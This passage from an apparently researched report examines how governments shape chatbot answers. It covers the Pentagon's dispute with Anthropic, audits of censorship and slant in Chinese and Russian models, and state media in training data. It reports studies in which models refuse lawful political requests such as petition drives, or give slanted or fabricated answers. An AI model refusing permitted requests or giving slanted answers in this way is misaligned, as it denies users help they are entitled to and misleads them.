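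Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

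Anthropic has drawn support from groups that often disagree with one another. The court record compiled by Clearinghouse includes briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of the competing AI companies OpenAI and Google. This breadth suggests that other suppliers and their staff feared similar treatment, though filing a brief is an easy way to object.

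### Pressure on suppliers, and their models' answers

In Besley and Prat's model, an incumbent who wants to suppress news must silence every media outlet, but Hegseth needed only one AI company to accept his terms. He said he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns, much as Montesinos could choose among Peru's opposition members of Congress. Having several suppliers therefore protects the public much less when the government wants a tool for its own use.

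OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI may have given in to pressure, but it may also have wanted the contract anyway or negotiated limits of its own. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" and said the government disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He had an obvious interest in both claims. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is stronger evidence because it rests largely on officials' own words and actions, but it concerns punishment for criticising the government's views on AI. She did not find that the government sought an electoral advantage.

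The surveillance restriction could matter more to an incumbent than a chatbot's answers. In China, facial recognition seems to have reduced protest without changing what people read. There is no evidence that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude against Trump's opponents, and "all lawful uses" would exclude anything illegal. But Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. If he is right, a government could watch its critics closely without breaking the law.

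There is no sign in the record that any of this changed a model's political answers. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what Claude could be used for, and the company kept its two restrictions despite the threat of losing a great deal of business. The purchasing rules do concern political answers, but none of the documents reports that a developer changed a model to comply or that an agency suspended one for ideological content. The October clause is also too recent to have had much effect on models already on sale.

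Auditors could look for such an effect with the before-and-after comparison that the Hungarian study suggests. July 2025 would be the dividing date, and developers that don't sell to the federal government would be the benchmark. Comparing a government version with the public one would show whether the change had spread to private customers. The notices that suppliers must send within seven days could help date some changes, but they go to the government, not the public. They also cover only changes that make a model worse, and a supplier that had altered its model's answers to please officials would probably describe the change as an improvement.

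## Tests of models built under state content rules or state ownership

Unlike the new American purchasing rules, China's content rules for chatbots have been in force long enough for researchers to test many of the models built under them. Researchers have also tested Russia's two best-known models, one of which comes from a state-controlled bank.

### How an audit measures censorship

An auditor needs questions about topics the government would plausibly want to control, and choosing them by intuition risks selecting those a model is already known to refuse. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, instead used records of past censorship. They drew 145 topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. Thirty less sensitive topics among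 these, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss openly, serve as a comparison.

A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next. If a chatbot refuses a question 36% of the time, a single try will show a refusal rate of either 0% or 100%. With 100 tries, the standard error of the measured rate falls to √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100), or about 5 percentage points.

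Repeating a test doesn't help if it has too few questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) screened 46 models by comparing their answers on topics sensitive in China with their answers to matching questions about other countries. The Chinese model Kimi K2 looked heavily censored when the screen used eight questions of each kind, with a gap of 88 percentage points, but the gap was only 9 points with 32 of each kind.

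Refusals are the easiest to score. Pan and Xu searched short answers for phrases such as "I cannot", and the results matched human readers' judgments more than 90% of the time. Omissions are harder to score because someone must decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. This avoids relying on one researcher's view of the truth, but most of the models were Western, so the method may overstate how much the others omit.

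To measure falsehoods, Pan and Xu classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. A slanted answer can still pass this test, and human judges disagree most about slant.

### What Pan and Xu found

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones. They asked each model all 145 questions in 100 separate conversations, in random order, but they could not get the full number from Baidu's Ernie Bot at every setting.

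| Model | Year tested | Share of questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, so the Chinese models differed from the other models much more consistently in refusals than in outright errors.

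The false answers were of three kinds. Some disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model's answer was that no official information in China identified him as an activist and that "China is a country ruled by law". Others avoided the subject, such as an answer on internet censorship that praised lawful management of the internet but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. The rest were fabrications, such as an answer that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

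A fabrication like this may not be deliberate. Models often invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training text, and decades of censorship have removed people like Liu from much of the Chinese internet. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found signs of bias from censored text in every model tested.

Pan and Xu therefore checked whether training text could explain the whole difference. If it could, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when questioned in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

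The Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30 less-sensitive questions, and the gap with American models was much smaller on those questions. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that Chinese companies had weaker technology or different customers, because either should affect answers on every subject.

The timing is also consistent with regulation increasing refusals. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. But this is only one model, and it was developed at a university, which may have made its developers less cautious.

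Pan and Xu compared different companies' models at a few points in time. Those companies differ in their data, engineering and aims as well as in the law they work under, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals. Comparing versions of the same model built before and after the rules would give stronger evidence.

The regulator's statements also support the link. In a report on the 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. A regulator has reason to exaggerate its success, but this is unusually direct evidence that companies changed their systems under government pressure.

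### Whether slanted answers are replacing refusals

Chinese developers have released several generations of models since Pan and Xu's tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine downloadable models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models politically sensitive pictures, asked about some of the same subjects in words, and collected 21,708 answers. They counted an answer as slanted if it advanced the Chinese government's account. One such answer described a column of tanks in central Beijing as a "military parade".

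Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refused | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

China's national standard gives developers a reason to make this change, because it discourages models from refusing ordinary questions about the political system. But the models also grew slightly larger between generations, and their typical answer became about four times longer, which leaves more room for slant.

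The scores are uncertain. Two American AI models judged every answer, and Yang and colleagues checked their judgments against those of three human experts on a sample of 200 answers. The experts often disagreed with one another about slant. The AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

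Counting only refusals would have made Qwen look increasingly open. A keyword search by Yang and colleagues found 73% of the refusals but only about 5% of the slanted answers.

Frank found a similar but less steady change when questioning Qwen's text models in Chinese. The 2024 model refused one of 16 prompts, the April 2025 model refused four, and the two models from February 2026 refused none. The average slant of their answers rose from 4.3 to the maximum of 5 on a five-point scale. On matching questions about other countries, such as one on the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, the same models scored about 1, which is neutral. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because one refusal in 16 prompts moves the rate by more than 6 percentage points and a single AI judge scored the slant.

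Models from different Chinese companies also differ. Human reviewers classed 94% of an older Qwen model's answers to Frank's questions in Chinese as propaganda, but none of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4, which were 88% accurate. Both companies are subject to the same national rules, so the rules don't fully determine a model's answers.

Refusals are still common when a user asks for help with criticism. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of the China-critical ones. The drop was 64 percentage points for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models.

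Some of the slant appears in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 the research institute CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 answering a question about Australia's view of the international order by praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese government messaging displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin responses.

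Qwen 3.5 did this on about 14% of those topics in either language, far less often than Kimi or DeepSeek. Yet Frank and Yang and colleagues found it the most slanted on Chinese subjects, so a model's ranking depends heavily on what the auditor asks. CEIAS also ran each question only once per language and used an AI model to score the answers.

### Requests to criticise and requests to organise

A model that refuses political requests may simply be cautious. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests that were identical except for the place names and the word for the government. The user might ask for help with a petition drive in Shanghai, in a city in a democracy such as Canada or Japan, or in an invented town. All the requests were for lawful, nonviolent activities.

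The researchers tested four leading models from China, four from the United States and two small downloadable models. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. When asked in English, they refused 86% of the political requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented town. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

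Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, and the rest asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. The requests were also split evenly between supporting and opposing the government's policy. The table gives the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all the locations.

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| User acts alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
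| User organises others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised the refusal rate by an average of 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. The Chinese models refused to help organise a rally for the government more often than they refused to help one person argue against it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

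Organising a harmless activity, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 points, so the models were not avoiding all group activity. The models could also distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly identified 95% of the solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation.

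When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points. The gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models evaded more requests without openly refusing them, for instance by sending the user to an official complaints office. They did this in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones.

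The American models were also cautious about China. The four of them refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. These refusals may reflect a precaution for the user's safety, or Chinese restrictions learned from the models' training text. Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot show what caused any model's behaviour. It also couldn't establish that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics compared with other harmful subjects, because the estimated difference was well within what chance could produce with eight models.

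An elected incumbent might benefit from a model that refuses to help anyone organise, because the refusal would hurt a new opposition group more than the governing party. The governing party already has staff, a membership list and ministers whom journalists cover, while the new group may have little more than a chatbot to help it plan a petition.

### Filters around a model and censorship in its weights

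The wording of a refusal can help show whether it comes from the model or from a filter outside it. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and word-for-word identical refusals to an outside filter. Refusals that vary in wording more likely come from the model itself. When *InfoOps Bench* sent its 200 China-critical prompts to Kimi K3, Moonshot's service blocked 55 of them with a content-filter error. A copy of the model running on someone else's computers would not have that filter.

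A downloaded copy keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, then tested a related model, DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's cloud service using 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 gave stock answers favourable to China 12.9% of the time and refused 0.5% of the time. Because the researchers selected the prompts this way, these figures don't describe political questions in general. DeepSeek does not run Microsoft's service, so a filter in DeepSeek's own app can't explain the answers.

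Censorship can also spread through distillation, the common practice of training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it. A foreign company could therefore offer its customers a censored chatbot without knowing it. Refusals can also be hard to predict. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

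The model often still contains the facts missing from its answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared the reasoning with the answers for the 99 most heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. Lin describes independent groups that recovered such information by retraining R1 on factual answers, or by altering the weights most closely associated with censorship. The changed models kept most of their other abilities.

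Downloaded copies are therefore easier to correct than an app, but someone has to notice the problem and know how to fix it. A business that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices has little reason to test its answers on Tibet. If the business later uses the same model to answer questions from the public, its answers on such topics will still be slanted.

### Sberbank's and Yandex's models in Russia

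The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, which makes the model GigaChat. GigaChat's main rival, YandexGPT, is made by the privately owned search company Yandex and powers the assistant Alice. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. The Lithuanian site Res Publica argues that this forced restructuring ended Yandex's independence from the state.

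Noels and colleagues found that both models refused most often in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Many refusals used identical wording, which suggests a filter. Among the models that answered, YandexGPT had one of the higher rates of omission, although its answers were shorter than most.

This comparison does not clearly support Gehlbach and Sonin's prediction of more slant under state ownership, since both models had high refusal rates and only the private one stood out for omissions. But two models are too few to test the prediction, and a private company under heavy pressure may behave much like a state-owned one.

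In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Russian president's human rights council, complained that Alice and another Russian chatbot would not discuss the legal status of occupied eastern Ukraine or the killing of civilians in Bucha. He said that even ChatGPT had answers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

By January 2026, Alice was answering such questions. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots on seven false or misleading claims about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice refused six of the seven questions in English but none in Russian, and six of its seven Russian answers supported the Kremlin's account. Res Publica says two evaluators scored all 126 answers.

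Samokhodskyi also filmed Alice starting to give a correct answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. This suggests that a filter checks the text as it appears, and it means the underlying model could produce the correct answer.

Alice seems to have gone from not answering to giving slanted answers, as Qwen did. Nobody has shown that Fadeyev's complaint caused the change, and a seven-question test gives only a rough idea of how often Alice's answers are misleading. But the difference between Alice's Russian and English answers is too large to attribute to chance.

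### How much this helps a ruling party at home

Nearly all these researchers questioned the models from abroad, often through APIs for software developers. The apps that people in China use can be stricter. When Pan and Xu tested the apps by hand, they found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. Their main figures may therefore understate the restrictions a Chinese user encounters.

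Users in China and Russia also have fewer alternatives to domestic models. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Nilsson-Julien reports that sanctions and regulation have severely limited access to Western models in Russia. Samokhodskyi calls Alice Russia's most popular AI assistant.

Even so, the effect on public opinion may be modest. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a sensitive event often ask about it only to test the chatbot, and a refusal does them little harm. It does more harm to someone who wants basic background and doesn't know what is missing. Slanted answers are more dangerous for that person than refusals, because a fluent answer gives them no reason to look elsewhere. But none of these audits measured what users believed afterwards.

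The Chinese government may gain more from AI used for censorship and surveillance than from chatbots. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, report that AI now does much of the work of censoring the Chinese internet, and that the government supports Uyghur and Tibetan language models to monitor what people say online. Citizens who never use a chatbot can still have posts removed or attract police attention.

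Another gap in the audits is that their questions are mostly about massacres, dissidents, territory and protest, whereas voters judge a government largely on prices, public services and corruption. CEIAS asked about the economy and corruption in other countries, but not in China. Auditors should also test whether a model gives accurate answers about staff shortages in its home country's hospitals or a contract won by a minister's friend.

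### National models in democracies

There seems to be no comparable published test of a national model in a democracy. The closest is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), a study of commercial models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions at the social media company Meta. Researchers asked ten models, including some of Meta's own, to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of these requests for five countries that restrict political speech and 14% for five freer ones.

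Results varied widely around the average. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against China's president or Thailand's king but produced every one requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material, whatever the country. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to criticise China's president but wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who, unlike China's president, faces competitive elections.

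These results give no sign that American models protected the American president. They show that a government's speech laws can be associated with a model's refusals in another country, since the researchers sent every request from Australia. The Oversight Board could not tell whether companies had done this deliberately. It also didn't compare incumbents with their opponents, so its results can't distinguish a model that protected only the government from one that refused to criticise any politician in the country.

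Auditors of a national model could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by changing only the party's name in each question. Different answers could still reflect real differences between the parties or in their press coverage, so the auditors would need many pairs of questions and a foreign model for comparison.

A change of government would provide a better test. If a model favours whoever is in office, its answers should soon become more favourable to the new governing party and less favourable to the old one. Slant that came only from years of friendly newspaper coverage would continue to favour the party that lost. Auditors can't run this test in China or Russia, where no election has recently changed who governs, but they could in any democracy that has a national model.

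## State media in the training data of commercial models

A government can also influence a chatbot that it neither owns nor regulates, because developers train their models on official text collected from the public web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

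The researchers use the term state-coordinated media for news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. One of their two collections contains 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, appear to have printed from central government scripts between 2012 and 2022. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

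### Official wording in the training text

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret, so Waight and colleagues started with CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from a huge archive of web pages. They searched it for pages that shared many five-word sequences with the state-coordinated articles. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that barely qualified as matches. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

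About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on which one. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall average. A model trained on this text would therefore learn about Chinese politics from writing that is much more official than the text as a whole.

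The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. But duplicates were removed from CulturaX, so some Wikipedia text may survive only on other sites that copied it. Searching for Wikipedia's wording instead of its web address lowered the ratio to about 12 to 1, which is probably the fairer comparison. Most of the matched documents shared only some passages with the official articles, and a page that quoted official language to criticise it could count as a match.

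To test whether commercial models had learned from similar text, the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' next words with the real ending. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. These percentages are low because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text.

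The official phrases were generally harder to guess than the ordinary ones. A model might also complete a slogan correctly because there is only one natural way to end it, but in a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the official openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones.

### An experiment on a small model

To test whether official text in the training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and further pretrained separate copies on different Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary web pages that showed little or no overlap with the state-coordinated articles. Every copy then went through the same post-training,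 mostly in English.

The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had made no difference. With 144 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

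This experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers chose each copy's training text and kept the rest of the process the same. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news did so most. After training on 64,000 documents, the copy given scripted news called Chinese local elections fair and added that the government severely punishes misconduct. The copy given the same amount of unscripted news also called them fair, but mentioned problems such as candidates needing the government's approval.

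The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share less vocabulary with it. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1. It shrank when they did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, which suggests that a slant may be larger in languages that a developer neglects during post-training.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that commercial models learn from a far more varied mixture, in which government text is a small fraction alongside neutral and critical writing. The researchers replied that government text is not a small fraction of the text about leaders and institutions. But they accept that they can't reproduce commercial training. They also note that their model differed in seeing the official text late in its training, and later text tends to have more influence. The experiment therefore shows that scripted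 news can slant a model, but not how much it has slanted ChatGPT or Claude.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If official Chinese text has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China when the question is in Chinese, because models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on its subject, without knowing which came from the Chinese question. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75% of the time when the subject was China, compared with 53% for other countries, which is close to chance.

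The researchers then used AI judges to test more models on a similar set of questions. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the higher percentage. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the answers were.

People may not ask a chatbot the questions that researchers write, such as whether a leader is a dictator, so the researchers collected 822 real requests from WildChat, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable.

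WildChat also gives a rough idea of how often people ask about politics. About 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics, though its users volunteered their conversations in return for free access and may not be typical. In a sample of the political requests, 47% asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or an opinion. A slanted essay can reach readers who never used the chatbot, as could letters that a ministry's staff drafted with a slanted system.

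The Chinese government probably gains little at home from having state media in the training data of commercial models, because it blocks ChatGPT and already controls domestic models through its content rules. An incumbent government whose citizens freely use American chatbots could gain more.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that text in that language mostly reflects one country's media. Hungary, Turkey and India, which all hold competitive elections, are among them. The researchers asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. They then compared the results with press-freedom scores from the advocacy group Reporters Without Borders.

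The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, Claude's answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the OpenAI models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

Unlike the experiment on Llama, this study shows only a correlation. Countries with low press freedom may also differ from the others in wealth, in how much their citizens write online and in how well the models handle their languages. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free categories.

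The results also provide only limited evidence about bias toward incumbents. The AI judge had to choose the answer that reflected better on the country, not on the governing party. Questions about individual leaders covered opposition figures as well as incumbents, and they produced much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions. The study therefore doesn't show that a model asked in Turkish favours the Turkish president over rivals. Still, some questions were about whether national elections are fair and whether the courts deserve trust. More favourable answers to these questions help a government whose opponents accuse it of rigging elections and packing the courts.

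### Newer models

All the commercial models in the main tests are old. Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by then the companies had essentially retired the models, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). The researchers therefore repeated the tests on the newest models available and put the results on a project website.

The website's *Model Audit* page covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and two DeepSeek models. Every model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. According to Good Authority, the link with press freedom also held when the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on 38 countries.

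In the main tests, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the new country comparison instead uses a panel of six AI judges, so its results depend less on the quirks of any one judge.

The gap has persisted across several generations of models from competing companies, so an accident in one company's training is unlikely to be the cause. DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret because Chinese content rules also apply to its models. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o and found that R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both languages. Direct control over a developer therefore seems to add substantially to any slant a model picks up from the web.

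### Patriotism and other explanations

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and they tested several for the country comparison:

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English text is unusually hostile to countries with little press freedom | Compare the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead | The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese |
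| Models give kinder answers about every country in some languages | Ask about the United States and China in the same languages | No similar pattern overall, though answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat kinder to China |
| The press-freedom scores are misleading | Use five measures from another research project | Similar results, but weaker for a government's technical ability to censor |
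| The AI judge is biased | Have GPT-4o judge Claude's answers as well | Almost no change |

Ordinary patriotism is harder to rule out. Chinese people may write more warmly about China than foreigners do, without any instruction from the government, and a model would learn this from their text. But if people everywhere did the same, a model should describe Norway more favorably in Norwegian than in English. The results for the freest countries don't fit this, so patriotism could explain the findings only if it were stronger where the press is less free.

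The experiment on Llama gives some support to the idea that patriotism in ordinary writing makes models more favourable to China, because even ordinary Chinese web pages had this effect. Scripted news had a larger effect, so patriotism in ordinary writing can't be the whole explanation. The government had also influenced the ordinary pages. Censors had removed some criticism before anyone could collect it, and some writers had presumably kept their criticism to themselves. A favourable sentence about the government may therefore come from pride, caution or an official script, and a model learns from it in the same way. Training another copy of Llama on writing by Chinese people who live abroad would help separate the effect of pride from the effects of caution and official scripts.

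Ideally, researchers would compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state-controlled media. Waight and colleagues say that none of their experiments can fully substitute for this comparison, but they argue that state influence explains all six results better than any rival account. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but we still don't know how much of the language gap comes from official text.

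### How official text comes to look neutral

ChatGPT answers questions about governments in its usual even tone, with no sign of when its wording came from a propaganda department. Waight and colleagues call this "laundering" because it separates a statement from its source.

Official text often enters a model's training data with nothing to identify it as official. Commercial newspapers print scripted articles as their own, and other websites copy passages from them. Only about 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include the websites of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. A developer that excluded every government and news site it knew of would therefore still collect most of the official wording.

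Users of a foreign chatbot have little reason to suspect that it repeats their own government's claims. They may trust it because their government doesn't own it.

### Which incumbents could gain most

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on models when it produces a lot of text on a subject and repeats the same phrases. They also expect more influence when its language is scarce in the training data and is spoken mainly in one country.

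Researchers tested the effect of language with a less political subject, childhood vaccination, on which health ministries publish standard advice. They asked models in each country's main language when a child should receive a given dose, and examined cases where the country's official advice differed from that of the United States. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the official local answer 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for a country with 98%. The model therefore seems more likely to give local advice when a language is spoken almost entirely in one country, but even then it usually gave some other answer, most often the American one.

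The Turkish government is better placed in this respect than Hugo Chávez was in Venezuela, because newspapers in Spain, Mexico and Argentina also cover Venezuelan politics in Spanish. Hungarian, like Turkish, is also spoken mainly in one country, and many friendly outlets repeated Fidesz's messages. But independent Hungarian journalists published online throughout its rule, so models could learn from their work too. India is a less clear case than its place among the 37 suggests, since the study tested only Hindi and many Indians read about politics in English or another Indian language.

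State outlets don't depend on subscribers and often make their articles free to read, so AI companies can easily collect them. Independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some, such as *The New York Times*, have sued to keep their articles out of training data. As its critics' work becomes harder to collect, an incumbent can gain influence over models without publishing anything new.

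This kind of influence is slow, however. A party that has just taken office can't quickly replace years of existing text, and nothing it publishes now will affect a model that has already finished training. A scandal that breaks a month before an election is unlikely to be in the training text. Many chatbots search the web for recent events, but the tests by Waight and colleagues provide little evidence about which sources those searches would find.

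There is no documented case of a government deliberately using this method to influence its own voters. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models' answers, though they expect future attempts. Osmonbekov notes that the *Nature* study does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

Some state-backed outlets seem to target AI models in other countries. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, on foreign propaganda sites that imitate real media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. A governing party could use the same technique on voters at home, but this would be difficult to prove because governments already have other reasons to publish free, repetitive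 news. Investigators would probably need an internal document, such as an order or a budget request, that named AI training as the purpose.

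## Experiments on whether a slanted chatbot changes votes

Audits can detect slanted answers, but those answers help an incumbent only if they change what people think or do. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare their views afterwards. Any difference should then come from the chatbot rather than from the kind of person who would choose it.

A chatbot can influence a voter in at least three ways. In open persuasion, it argues for one side and the user can tell. In quiet slant, it tilts its answer to someone who only asked for information. In omission, it leaves out a fact or refuses to answer, as the transport ministry's chatbot did when asked about the minister. Researchers have studied open persuasion most and omission hardly at all, although a government wanting to avoid notice would probably prefer omission or quiet slant.

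### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of open persuasion in three national elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. The model had instructions to stay polite and factual and to tailor its arguments to each person. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

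*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The scale measures preference rather than votes, so someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the other candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

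Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

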